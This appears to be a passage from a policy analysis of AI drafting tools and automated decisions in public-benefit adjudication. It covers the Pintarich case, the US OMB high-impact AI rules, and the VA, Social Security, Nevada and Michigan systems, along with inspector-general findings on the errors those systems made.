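An Australian court considered what counts as a decision in a case about a computer-generated letter. Joseph Pintarich owed about A$1.16 million in tax and interest, and his accountant asked the tax office to cancel the interest, which was about A$335,000. An official named Celantano entered information into a template and sent the resulting letter without reading it. The letter stated that the office agreed to accept A$839,115, including interest. Relying on the letter, Pintarich borrowed money from a bank and paid on time, but the tax office later demanded most of the remaining interest.

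In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three appeal judges thought the letter naturally meant that the payment would settle the whole debt. Two of them still ruled against Pintarich, holding that a decision needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. Celantano had agreed to a payment date but had never reached a conclusion about canceling the interest. The Tax Institute (2018) reported that the High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018.

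Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that Celantano had the authority to decide, was doing his ordinary job and sent something that anyone would take for a decision. Kerr saw no difference between this case and one in which an official dictates a letter, gets back the wrong text and signs it unchecked. He argued that letting the agency disown the letter would "turn on its head fundamental principles of administrative law". The majority expected such cases to be rare, but Kerr doubted this because officials and automated systems increasingly work together.

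Under the majority's test, Alvarez and Brandt both made decisions. Cole's position is less clear. Unlike Celantano, who never considered the question his letter answered, Cole read an argument for the hotel and accepted it, which is a mental process of a sort. The trial judge had described a stricter test, in which the official considers the application and the reasons given for it, and Cole would probably fail that test.

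The majority's rule can also hurt the person it seems to protect. Suppose Alvarez decides for the hotel, but the tool mistakenly drafts a ruling for Boyle and Alvarez signs it unread. The agency could argue that nobody had decided to pay Boyle, even if she had already spent the money on rent. On Kerr's view, the ruling would be a decision and the hotel would have to appeal. Kerr's view seems better for benefits, because people can rely on what they receive and a higher body can still correct a ruling that nobody properly considered.

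### Tools that assist a decision in Canada

Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers systems that assist an official's decision as well as those that replace it. A tool that recommends a decision is therefore covered even if the agency proves that Brandt made up her own mind. Because Brandt and Cole use the same tool, this avoids much of the argument over who decided. It is less certain whether the directive covers a tool that only writes up Alvarez's conclusion, since such a tool may not assist the decision itself.

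A wide scope does not ensure that the official plays a genuine part in the decision, so tribunals still need rules for their members, such as the Veterans Review and Appeal Board's ban on AI-generated reasoning. Cole would plainly breach that ban. Brandt might too, despite reading the whole record, because the tool wrote the reasoning first. The Canadian board is stricter here than the UK regulator, whose criteria do not require the reviewer to have written the reasons.

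### What a signed ruling can prove

Four elements recur in these tests, though no single test spells out all of them. A signed ruling is poor evidence for most of them:

| Element | Where it matters most | What the signed ruling shows | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority to depart from the draft | UK guidance | The referee's formal power | Past departures that brought no penalty |
| Access to the record | *Goldberg*, UK guidance | A list of exhibits, which software can also write | Logs of the files and recordings the referee opened |
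| Actual consideration | *Goldberg*, UK guidance, *Pintarich* | Very little | A dated note from before the draft |
| The referee's own reasons | *Goldberg*, the Canadian veterans' board | The reasons, but not who chose them | The referee's instructions and the original draft |

Actual consideration is the hardest to prove, so it matters a great deal who has to prove it. The GDPR requires an organization to be able to show that it handles personal data lawfully, and the UK regulator wants a record of each reviewer's involvement. In Australia, Celantano explained in court what he had and had not considered. In the United States, the *Morgan* cases would generally prevent Boyle from questioning Cole in this way, and Cole's ruling looks almost the same as Alvarez's.

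Computer logs would help Boyle, but they are stronger evidence of neglect than of care. A log showing that Cole never opened the recording would be strong evidence that the ruling rests on the draft, but one showing that Brandt played all of it would not prove that Brandt was listening. Brandt's two corrections are better evidence, particularly if they changed findings that mattered. Alvarez could rely on a note from the day of the hearing if Alvarez wrote it and did not have the tool produce it afterwards.

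## US federal rules on high-impact AI and how they apply to drafting tools

US federal agencies must test an AI tool, assess its effects and monitor it if its output is a "principal basis" for decisions that seriously affect people. The rule comes from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees the management of federal agencies. Agencies must do most of this work before they start using the tool. A court, by contrast, gets involved only after someone has lost a case, when it asks whether a person made the decision.

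### The 2024 and 2025 memoranda

OMB issued its earlier memorandum, M-24-10, in March 2024, according to the Department of Veterans Affairs' *Pioneering the Future*. It required agencies to list their uses of AI and label some of them rights-impacting or safety-impacting. Agencies had to presume that a label applied to certain listed uses, as the Department of Justice's *AI Inventory* (2025) explains.

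M-24-10 defined AI as rights-impacting if its output was a principal basis for a decision about a specific person or organization, and that decision had a legal or similarly significant effect on, for example, access to government benefits. The memo's list of uses presumed to be rights-impacting had a lower threshold, covering AI that would "control or significantly influence" outcomes such as eligibility for a benefit.

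The Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, replaced M-24-10 on April 3, 2025. It merged M-24-10's two labels into one, high-impact AI. AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for what an agency decides or does, and the consequences for such things as a person's civil rights, privacy, health or access to critical government services are legal, material, binding or significant.

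Agencies must presume that certain uses of AI are high-impact, including deciding requests for critical federal benefits, determining continued eligibility, detecting fraud and deciding penalties. The presumption also covers machine translation that directly informs a decision, so software that translates a claimant's testimony could need safeguards even if a person writes the whole ruling.

Accounts differ on how much the test changed. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) contrasts the 2024 wording, "control or significantly influence", with the 2025 wording about a principal basis. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'* calls the definitions relatively similar. They are, but the change Brookings identified matters for drafting tools because in 2025 OMB also put the words "principal basis" into the list of presumed uses.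 A tool that drafts benefit rulings with a recommended outcome would almost certainly influence the results, so M-24-10 presumed it to be rights-impacting. Under M-25-21, an agency can argue that the presumption does not apply because the tool's output is not a principal basis for the decision.

An agency official who determines that a use in one of the listed categories is not high-impact must explain why in writing and notify the chief AI officer, who can reverse the determination at any time. The agency must also publish a summary of each determination and the reason for it.

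### Safeguards, pilots and waivers

M-25-21 requires seven practices for high-impact AI. The right-hand column gives an example of how an agency might apply each one to a drafting tool:

| Required practice | Example for a tool that drafts rulings |
|---|---|
| Testing before use | Run the tool on closed appeals and compare its drafts with rulings by people who did not see them |
| Impact assessment | Describe the tool's purpose, data, costs and effects on rights, and have someone in the agency who did not develop it review the assessment |
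| Ongoing monitoring | Check whether denials rise after the supplier updates the model |
| Training for operators | Have adjudicators practice on drafts that omit a decisive exhibit |
| Human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable | Let adjudicators switch the tool off and write the ruling themselves |
| Human review and a chance to appeal | Use the existing appeal process |
| Feedback from users and the public | Ask claimants' representatives what the drafts get wrong |

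None of these practices requires the agency to tell a claimant that AI drafted the ruling. Driscoll wrote in The Nevada Independent that the earlier federal guidance would have imposed notice and appeal requirements.

Agencies had 365 days, until April 3, 2026, to document that they followed the practices. They must stop using any high-impact AI that does not comply, unless the chief AI officer has granted a waiver or the use is a pilot.

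The chief AI officer can waive one or more of the practices after finding in writing that following them would, on balance, leave people's safety or rights less protected, or would unacceptably obstruct essential work. A benefit agency with a large backlog might rely on the second ground, arguing that pausing for testing would make people wait longer for money. The officer must assess the specific system, recertify the waiver every year and report it to OMB within 30 days. The agency must also publish a summary of the waiver.

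Pilots are exempt from the seven practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. The agency should still follow the practices where practicable. When possible, it must also notify people who may interact with the AI and let them opt in or out. OMB did not define "limited", so one agency could treat 500 live appeals over six months as a pilot while another treats them as ordinary use. Whether claimants "interact" with a tool that only the adjudicator operates is also debatable. If they do not, an agency could draft their rulings with AI during a pilot without offering them a choice.

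### When a draft is a principal basis

M-25-21 can still cover a drafting tool when an adjudicator must sign every ruling. The Office of Management and Budget wrote that AI can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight". But it added in a footnote that AI can be part of the process for a high-impact decision without being high-impact itself, because its output may not "actually" serve as a principal basis for that decision.

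The word "actually" makes the test depend on what adjudicators do with the output, not only on the agency's procedure. If they treat a draft as one argument among several and often reject it, the footnote probably applies. If they almost always adopt its conclusion, the agency will struggle to identify another basis for the decisions.

The phrase "a principal basis" also allows a decision to have more than one, so an adjudicator who relied equally on the hearing and the draft could still bring the tool within the definition. Brookings paraphrases the test as "the principal basis", which would be much narrower, because an agency could always argue that the main basis of a ruling is the record.

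How often adjudicators depart from drafts is therefore the natural evidence, but the rate needs a comparison. Suppose three offices use a tool that recommends outcomes, and each has a second group of adjudicators decide the same 100 appeals without seeing the drafts:

| Office | Outcomes that differ from the draft when adjudicators read it | Outcomes that differ when they do not see it | Is the draft a principal basis? |
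|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 32 | Probably not |
| B | 2 | 20 | Almost certainly |
| C | 2 | 3 | Uncertain |

In Office B, the draft changes the outcome of at least 18 appeals. Office C has the same departure rate, but its adjudicators would have reached nearly all the same outcomes without the drafts. If they study the record and agree with the draft, the record is arguably the basis for their decisions, but if they read only the draft before signing, the draft is the basis, even though it is usually right. Office C would need to know which its adjudicators are doing before it could rely on the footnote.

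A tool that drafts a decision for a chosen outcome is unlikely to be high-impact, because the adjudicator decides the case before the tool produces any output. Its classification could change if adjudicators began asking it who should win.

Under this test, an agency that wants to avoid the safeguards would try to show that adjudicators often reject the drafts, but frequent rejections also suggest that the drafts are poor. A better model would lead to fewer rejections and so make the high-impact label harder to avoid. That is reasonable, because adjudicators who rarely find a mistake may check less carefully, and catching errors then depends more on testing and monitoring.

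Another difficulty is that an agency has to classify the tool before it goes into use, when it has no data on how often adjudicators depart from the tool's drafts. The list of presumed uses covers "expected use", so the agency can predict that rate, and a pilot would let it measure the rate. It should then repeat the measurement, because adjudicators may defer more as they get used to the tool.

Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings analysis, calls the definition of high-impact AI "extremely narrow" in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, says it can be very hard to tell whether AI is a principal basis for a decision. She thinks it would be much easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process.

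Her test would be simpler to apply but would cover far more software. Stanford RegLab (2024), a university research group, had objected to such breadth in its comments on OMB's proposals. It argued that software for digitizing documents or finding evidence should not trigger the same lengthy process as AI used to make determinations, especially in benefit programs. It warned that special appeals against every minor use of AI could bring a system "to its knees".

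RegLab's point is persuasive for a program that turns a scanned letter into searchable text, but less so for one that chooses which evidence an official reads. A workable compromise would be to presume that a tool is high-impact if it recommends an outcome or selects the evidence for a decision, and to exempt it only if the agency has measured its influence.

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) shows how far an agency can take the narrow reading. It classified two of its nearly 450 AI uses as high-impact, FedScoop reported. It excluded a tool that extracts details from notices about children separated from their parents, and another that extracts details from reports about the safety of children released from federal care. HHS said both tools only extract data and check for completeness. In 2024, it said a very similar tool for the safety reports also recommended which ones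 to handle first.

A third HHS tool, still in development or acquisition, would use generative AI to "do the first cut at scoring" scholarship essays. HHS did not list it as presumed high-impact. This omission is harder to defend than the two exclusions because a first score is close to a recommended outcome. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, questioned whether HHS was reading the definition faithfully and noted that its justifications were only two sentences long.

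### The 2025 inventory

Agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025 and classified 445 of them, or 12.3 percent, as high-impact. Brookings and Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* both give these totals but differ on how many agencies took part and how fast the number of uses grew. FedScoop's article on OMB's consolidated file reports that another 110 uses were presumed high-impact but judged not to be.

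In 2024, 16.5 percent of uses had a rights- or safety-impacting label. The share then fell, partly because the inventory grew so much, even though the number of labeled uses rose from 351 to 445. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years. Agencies kept the stricter classification for 175 of them, removed it from 32, and added it to eight. In over half of the 32 removals, agencies explained that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

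So most agencies did not use the new wording to drop existing labels. But the matching cannot show how agencies would have classified new tools under the old test, and most generative drafting tools are new.

The information about safeguards is much weaker. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, which rebuilt OMB's file as a public register, counts these answers for the 445 high-impact uses:

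| Safeguard | Established | In progress | Not applicable | Not stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | 45 | 82 | 0 | 318 |
| Impact assessment | 37 | 91 | 0 | 317 |
| Independent review | 37 | 90 | 0 | 318 |
| Ongoing monitoring | 40 | 87 | 0 | 318 |
| Appeal process | 16 | 78 | 34 | 317 |

The Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) required agencies to answer the questions about appeals only for high-impact uses that were fully deployed. Many of the 317 blank answers therefore belong to pilots and tools in development, and a blank does not necessarily mean that a tool lacks an appeal process. But the rule does not excuse every blank, because Brookings found that more than 85 percent of the deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information.

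The low number of appeal processes is also less alarming for benefits than for police software, for example. People who lose a benefit claim can usually appeal already, and M-25-21 lets agencies extend that process to decisions made with AI. It would be more useful to know whether the person hearing the appeal can see what the AI produced, but the inventory does not record this.

Some drafting may not have its own entry in an agency's AI inventory. OMB let agencies report common commercial uses collectively, including writing first drafts of documents, summarizing long reports and transcribing interviews. High-impact uses still need individual entries, but someone has to recognize that they are high-impact first. If a claims examiner asks a general chatbot to write the reasons for a denial, the inventory might show only that the agency's staff use AI for first drafts.

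### Veterans Affairs and Social Security

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) classified 215 of its 367 AI uses as high-impact, by far the most of any agency. MeriTalk reported that 138 of the 367 were deployed, 21 were pilots, 136 were in development or acquisition, and 72 were retired.

Military Times reported that VA classifies its toxic-exposure memo tool as high-impact. VA's press office had stressed that the tool makes no decisions about claims, so VA could have tried the argument that HHS made for its data extraction tools. The two departments therefore classified fairly similar software differently. VA's choice is better supported because a veteran could lose a claim if the memo omits a deployment.

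The inventory also gives results the press office had not mentioned for the memo tool: 98.12 percent accuracy, more than 181,000 forms and an estimated 54,581 hours saved. The time saved is about 18 minutes per form, whereas VA says a memo takes 30 to 60 minutes by hand. If the accuracy figure refers to whole forms, about 3,400 of them contained a mistake. If it refers to individual answers, the number of forms with mistakes could be higher, because each form has several answers. The accuracy figure does not show how many mistakes the processors caught.

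Published accounts of VA's other benefit tools describe their purpose but not their classification. Nextgov/FCW counted 28 entries about processing government benefits, most not yet deployed. They include the planned ratings summarization tool and the AICES indexing agent. Both select evidence for a claims processor, so VA could classify them like the memo tool or apply the footnote.

An older tool, Automated Decision Support, shows why a summary can be a principal basis for a decision. It collects evidence from a veteran's file and federal records into a summary sheet for the official who decides the rating. According to The War Horse, a news site that covers the military, VA's inspector general found in 2023 that the tool had missed relevant information and identified false evidence, which led to inaccurate decisions. VA made changes, and the inspector general accepted its progress in December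 2025. Jason Anderson, a former claims rater, still described the tool as "hit or miss" and said he often had to find what it had overlooked.

VA's inventory also lists Smart Ratings Recommendation, which would propose a disability rating for a claims processor to review and approve. It is the closest known VA counterpart to Nevada's tool and fits the category of benefit decisions presumed high-impact almost exactly. If processors approved most of the ratings, VA would find it hard to argue that the output was not a principal basis for the decisions. But VA told The War Horse that it has paused the project indefinitely.

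Another project may test the limits of the pilot exemption. At an April 2026 hearing, Representative Jack Bergman, a Michigan Republican, said that VA had been piloting AI since August 2025 to fill out disability questionnaires from veterans' medical records. The War Horse noted that VA's website lists a similar program as not yet deployed. If they are the same project, VA had run it for about eight months while publicly listing it as still in development.

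The Social Security Administration classified nine of its 33 AI uses as high-impact, according to AI Analytics, but the totals do not show which nine. Brookings counted 17 uses that support service delivery or benefits. Insight, which the Social Security Administration (2024) listed in an earlier inventory, would be hard to classify. It checks decisions that someone has already drafted, so the drafts do not start from its output, but an alert can still lead an adjudicator to change a finding. The agency has replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", but this does not change its duties, and its website still refers to M-25-21.

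There is little evidence about compliance since the April 2026 deadline. FedScoop reported that several agencies changed their inventories around that date, some adding detail and others removing the high-impact label. Friedler was disappointed that VA's 2025 entries gave less detail about managing risks than its 2024 entries. VA told Military Times that it monitors its deployed high-impact uses and discontinues any that it cannot bring into compliance, but this describes a policy and doesn't show whether VA has followed it. In September 2025, a GAO recommendation that VA update its inventory was still open.

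Since April 2026, no auditor appears to have published a finding on whether a tool that drafts or summarizes for benefit decisions complies with the seven practices. The nearest evidence is from health care, where VA required testing for its dedicated note-taking tool but not for its general chat tools because it had labeled only the note-taking tool high-impact, according to VA OIG. Benefit agencies could have the same gap if they label a specialized drafting tool as high-impact but overlook the general chatbot available to every employee.

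### Whether federal rules covered Nevada's tool

Driscoll wrote that federal guidance from the Biden administration would have classified Nevada's project as presumptively rights-impacting, and that the Trump administration rolled that guidance back in January 2025. He is right about the classification, because Nevada's tool is designed to recommend who should win an unemployment appeal, which would significantly influence the outcome. A federal agency using the same tool under M-24-10 would have had to presume it was rights-impacting.

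M-24-10 governed federal agencies, and Nevada's department is a state agency. M-25-21 is similarly limited to AI that federal agencies use or that others use on their behalf, and OMB states that the memo does not create rights or obligations for the public. Nevada decides these appeals under its own statute, through its own referees, so the federal money that paid for the tool is a weak basis for arguing that the state acts on the federal government's behalf.

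President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but OMB memorandum M-24-10 was a separate document and remained in place until OMB replaced it in April 2025.

The federal government gave states some guidance in April 2024, when the Department of Agriculture issued a framework for AI in the food programs it funds and HHS issued a plan for programs such as Medicaid. Both drew on M-24-10's approach to rights-impacting AI. Neither document applied to Nevada's unemployment appeals, because the Department of Labor oversees unemployment insurance.

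Edelman's *Speed, Accuracy, and Risk* claims more cautiously that having a state employee review each recommendation "seemingly aligns" with the Biden administration's guidelines. A state can follow those guidelines voluntarily, but human review was only one of the safeguards and would not have exempted the tool from the others.

Nevada could still use the federal test, since its planned investigations of disagreements would supply most of the data for a departure rate. The Department of Labor could ask the state to report that rate with its quarterly quality scores.

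## From drafting aid to automated decision

The influence of a drafting tool can grow after an agency has tested and approved it. Automation creep is easiest to detect as a series of separate changes, because each one leaves traces in the agency's logs, budgets or procedures:

| Step | What changes | Observable sign |
|---|---|---|
| Optional use | Referees choose in each appeal whether to request a draft | Many rulings still begin without one |
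| Default use | Every file opens with a draft in it | Almost no rulings begin without one, even in short appeals where the tool wastes time |
| Staffing and targets assume use | Managers count on the time saved | A higher quota, or a budget that leaves posts empty and cites the tool |
| Review of samples only | Referees study some drafts and sign the rest | Signed rulings whose recordings and exhibits nobody opened, or a written sampling rule |
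| Issue without review | The agency sends out rulings that nobody has read | No official's login attached to the ruling |

Staffing and targets can push referees to sign drafts they would otherwise rewrite, even if nobody tells them to check less carefully. Suppose a referee has 60 hours a month for writing and needs 90 minutes per ruling, so she finishes 40. The agency introduces drafts that take 30 minutes to review and sets a target of 100. Reviewing them all takes 50 hours, which leaves her enough time to rewrite six. If ten of the 100 drafts are wrong, as Nevada's contract would allow, she has to miss the target, work extra hours or sign some of the wrong drafts without rewriting them.

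The UK Home Office has already moved from full checks to samples for its asylum summaries, although officials still decide each claim.

An agency can also start at the last step, or extend a tool to harder cases without changing the review procedure. VA has done both, with different systems.

### VA's evidence-gathering tool

VA's Automated Decision Support tool began in December 2021 as a pilot at the Boise office. It covered veterans seeking an increased rating for high blood pressure, a condition VA chose because the rating criteria are objective. The software extracted blood pressure readings and prescriptions from VA treatment records and put them on a summary sheet. The sheet included an instruction for claims processors to check other sources by hand.

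VA OIG's *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (2023) examined 60 of the first 183 claims. Some sheets left out blood pressure readings or medication. Others gave wrong readings, or did not show that a reading came from an emergency room visit, when blood pressure may be unusually high.

VA had decided 16 of the 60 claims inaccurately. VA OIG attributed these decisions mainly to the project's guidance for staff, which differed from VA's manual on how to identify a veteran's predominant blood pressure and when the medical evidence was sufficient. The War Horse's account, by contrast, linked the decisions to the tool's errors.

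VA's reviewers reported 100 percent accuracy for sheets that the inspectors had found deficient, and a contractor later found deficiencies on every sheet it examined. VA had reviewed the quality of only three of the 183 decisions. An agency that can't tell whether summaries are reliable in a pilot this small has little basis for letting staff depend on them later.

By January 2023, VA had added 56 diagnostic codes and was processing automated claims at eight offices. In 2026, press secretary Pete Kasperowicz told Nextgov/FCW that VA planned to extend the tool to more conditions and types of claim, so that "a greater percentage of claims will be eligible for automated processing."

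"Automated processing" here still means preparing a claim for a person to decide. If the software finds enough medical evidence, it sends the claim to a claims processor for a rating. If not, it orders a medical exam or drafts a request for one. Staff used to judge whether the evidence was sufficient, and the pilot's guidance on this was wrong. The software now makes the initial judgment.

### Death benefits granted without an official

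VA's automated decisions on survivors' claims come from Pension Automation, a system that is older than Automated Decision Support and separate from it. It uses fixed rules, not generative AI. The system extracts data from documents such as the application and the death certificate. If the claim meets every rule, it grants a monthly payment and produces the decision and the letter without anyone at VA having to see the claim. It cannot deny claims, and any it cannot grant go to staff.

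This system expanded from an easier question to a harder one. VA says the system has automatically granted benefits since 2014 to survivors who qualify under a provision covering veterans with a total disability rating, which VA can largely check in its own records. In November 2019, VA began automating grants that depend on whether a service-connected condition caused the veteran's death, which can require medical judgment.

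VA OIG's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (April 2026) covers about 8,100 automated grants of these claims from September 2023 through August 2024. Inspectors examined a random sample of 160. Half the sample involved high blood pressure because early tests had suggested a higher risk of error in those cases, and the inspectors weighted the results to correct for the oversampling.

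| Problem | Grants affected, out of 160 |
|---|---|
| The decision did not list the evidence as required | 160 |
| The decision lacked the full explanation required at the time | 159 |
| The letter did not list the evidence as required | 145 |
| The letter omitted findings in the survivor's favor | 145 |
| An internal sheet listed conditions in the wrong order | 134 |
| The error affected payment | 9 |

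Almost all the decisions and letters had legal or procedural problems, but the evidence supported most of the grants. Many of the problems were in the explanation, and they differ greatly in importance. Listing conditions in the wrong order on an internal sheet hardly matters to a survivor, but leaving out a favorable finding can matter because such findings generally bind VA if it reviews the claim again.

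The payment errors included grants without medical evidence linking the death to a service-connected disability, failures to verify eligibility, and wrong start dates. VA OIG reported that at least 2 percent of grants had such errors, with at least $2.7 million in improper payments. These figures are deliberately cautious. The central estimates are about 5 percent and $6.7 million, but both are very uncertain because the sample had only nine cases.

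The inspectors did not examine a matching sample of death claims decided by staff, so their review can't show that the software did worse than people. Staff told the inspectors that claims processors often used the shorter explanation too. VA OIG's *Review of VBA's Processing of Adverse Actions for Service-Connected Disability Compensation* (2026) estimates that staff made at least one error in about 34 percent of 27,100 cases involving reductions in compensation. Those cases are too different to compare directly with death claims, but the estimate is a good reason not to assume that human processing is nearly free of error.

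The software repeated a known fault for years. In April 2020, a VA analyst reported that the software's decisions listed only the death certificate as evidence. VA closed the report that month without changing the system because it believed the letter and the decision together listed enough evidence. The same fault appeared throughout the 2023 to 2024 sample, and inspectors found similar errors in 20 decisions from September and October 2025.

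VA's quality checks were unlikely to find the problem. The checklist for automated claims covered whether the system had extracted the data correctly, followed its rules and reached the right result, but not the list of evidence or the favorable findings. VA argued that its checklist for staff decisions is designed to catch variation between people, which does not arise in a system with fixed rules. That is a fair reason for using different checklists, but not for leaving the legally required notice out of the checklist for automated claims.

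The PACT Act of 2022 required VA to describe how its modernization plan would incorporate certain principles, among them that automation "should not be end-to-end" and that claims processors should continue to make the decisions to grant benefits. VA's plan did not disclose that some death benefits involved no human decision. VA's lawyers had advised that the principles were aspirational and would not prevent automatic payment of certain survivor benefits. Even if the principles were only aspirational, Congress needed an accurate description of the system to judge whether VA was following them.

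In response to the review, VA maintained that the automated decisions comply with the law and questioned how the inspectors had handled the blood pressure claims. It agreed to revise the checklist and planned to improve the explanations, evidence dates and favorable findings by October 31, 2026, after moving to a new platform. It had already dropped the requirement for a full explanation in March 2025, the month the inspectors shared their preliminary findings. The rule then matched what the software and many staff were already doing. The inspectors accepted that short explanations are often adequate but noted that the software cannot detect when a case needs a longer one.

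The web page for VA OIG's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* lists the recommendation to fix the automation as open, and the recommendations about the checklist and the plan for Congress as closed on July 8, 2026.

### Michigan and Kansas

Unlike VA's system, which can only grant benefits, Michigan's unemployment system, MiDAS, issued fraud findings against claimants without human review from October 2013 to August 2015. When records conflicted, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer checked, and it could treat a failure to respond as grounds for finding fraud. The penalty could be four times the benefits in question.

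The state later reviewed about 40,000 findings that the software had made alone and reversed about 85 percent of them. It also reversed about 44 percent of roughly 22,600 findings in which staff had played some part. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, but the reversals in the second group are a reason not to assume that a finding was adequately reviewed just because staff were involved.

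Michigan stopped issuing fully automated fraud findings in 2015, which shows that an agency can reverse full automation. Officials designed both MiDAS and VA's death-benefit system to issue decisions without review, so neither is a clear example of automation creep. They are better evidence of the effects of full automation than of how a drafting tool might come to make decisions on its own.

Evidence of automated decisions in Kansas is very limited. PYMNTS's *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (2026), drawing on a Route Fifty article, reports that machines now handle "call transcription and auto-adjudication" for the state's labor department while workers focus on cases that need human judgment. It does not explain which issues the software decides, whether it can deny benefits or whether anyone reviews the results. "Auto-adjudication" could mean only that the software clears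 a claim when the employer and the claimant agree on why the job ended.

Two other accounts of the Kansas system do not mention automatic decisions. StateTech's *How Kansas Used AI, Cloud and Data to Modernize Constituent Services* (2026) lists chatbots, transcription and AI-assisted software development, and says AI does not replace employees. The Kansas Department of Labor's staffing plan for 2026 aims for 20 to 25 adjudicators in normal times and at least 35 in a serious downturn, when claims rise, so people still decide some claims. Kansas may well decide simple issues automatically, but there is not enough evidence to treat it as an example of a drafting aid coming to make decisions.

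### What kept VA's evidence tool an aid

After nearly five years, Automated Decision Support still does not rate disability claims. Margarita Devlin, acting head of VA's benefits branch, told lawmakers that "our people are making the decisions" and that the automation "will not deny a claim," according to GovCIO Media & Research's *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims*. This is true of disability claims, but VA's death-benefit system makes the decision itself when it grants a claim.

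The PACT Act's principles may have helped keep people in charge of ratings, but they can't be the whole explanation, because they did not stop the automatic death-benefit grants. The design of the tool probably matters more. A claims processor given a sheet of blood pressure readings still has to supply the rating and the reasons, but one given a full draft ruling could send it without thinking.

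The sheets' faults also gave staff such as Jason Anderson, the former claims rater, a reason to keep reading the file. This protection will weaken as the tool improves. VA has not published how often claims processors look beyond the sheet. The evidence shows that VA's procedures kept the tool as an aid, but it shows much less about how independently people work when they use it.

Another protection is that claims processors can override VA's rating software. VA OIG (2026) calls the override process critical to accurate decisions and makes five recommendations to improve it, all of which VA accepted. Insight, Social Security's checking software, has a similar advantage because it runs on a draft that someone has already written.

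Adding a proposed rating to the evidence sheet would be a clear sign of change at VA. With a rating and reasons already in place, a claims processor could finish a case with a click. VA's Smart Ratings Recommendation project would have supplied a proposed rating, but VA has paused it.

### What changes when software writes the reasons

A language model could correct most of the defects that inspectors found in VA's death-benefit letters by listing every document with its date, setting out the favorable findings and writing a full explanation. Survivors would then know what VA had accepted and what to contest. But the model could reduce the number of poorly explained decisions from 160 to almost none without fixing any of the nine payment errors. Inspectors and claimants would then lose one of the easiest ways to tell that nobody had considered a case closely.

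The type of case that can be automated also changes. Fixed rules cover only some claims, and VA's system sends the rest to staff. A language model can write a ruling on almost any file, including one that depends on credibility, like Teresa Boyle's. Developers can instruct a model to stop when facts are missing, and Afane and colleagues found that a procedure for doing so worked well on unemployment questions. But someone has to build in that safeguard and keep it even when it slows the office down.

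Unlike fixed rules, a generative model can also produce varying output, and it may give different reasons for the same result. VA's argument for a lighter checklist therefore does not apply to generative tools, and an agency would have to check the reasons as well as the outcomes.

Written reasons are easier to check than a bare result. A referee who reads that Boyle lost because she "never contacted her supervisor" can compare that sentence with the telephone log. Many people accused of fraud through MiDAS got no such account of the evidence against them. However, written reasons also make a careless review harder to detect.

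### Whether Nevada's signature will be enough

Nevada's sign-off rule seems likely to last. Under state law, a referee holds the hearing, and dropping the sign-off would break officials' public promise of human review. The department has also shown some restraint. It kept testing the tool well past its planned launch, and it abandoned a separate plan to use AI for invoicing because it did not meet expectations, The Nevada Independent reported.

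Critics such as Senator Skip Daly expect that referees will come to sign drafts out of habit, without properly reviewing them. Research on anchoring makes this plausible, though findings on automation bias are mixed. The Home Office's move to sampling shows that an agency can reduce checks soon after a pilot. But neither the research nor the Home Office example shows that Nevada's referees will stop reading the record, particularly since they will have heard the witnesses themselves.

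The two predictions can both be true. A sign-off rule blocks the last step, issuing rulings without an official's approval, but it does not prevent default use, higher targets or cursory review. Nevada could keep its promise for decades while referees examined only the drafts that looked odd. However, a low revision rate alone would not prove the critics right.

### Where the tools are now

On the evidence available in early December 2026, the tools are at very different points:

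| Tool | Position | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada's appeals tool | No confirmed position in live cases | Testing on old appeals in March 2026, with no published count of live rulings since |
| VA, Automated Decision Support | Default use for eligible claims | The software gathers evidence automatically, and a claims processor decides the rating |
| VA, toxic-exposure memos | Probably default use | VA reports more than 181,000 forms, which the software fills in automatically |
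| VA, ratings summarization tool and AICES agent | Not yet in use | VA's 2025 inventory lists both as in development or acquisition |
| VA, Smart Ratings Recommendation | Not in use | VA has paused the project |
| VA, Pension Automation | Issue without review, for grants only | The inspector general confirmed grants with no human involvement |

Nevada's tool would apparently start at default use, because the department describes a single process in which the tool handles each appeal before the referee rules. Officials have heavily promoted the time savings, but they do not appear to have published a higher quota or a staffing cut that depends on those savings. Kasperowicz similarly expects Automated Decision Support to reduce the workload of VA's claims processors, but that expectation is not a target that assumes they will use it.

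For both agencies, the next useful evidence would be how many rulings each person must finish in a month, how that number was set, and how often people open the underlying documents before they sign.
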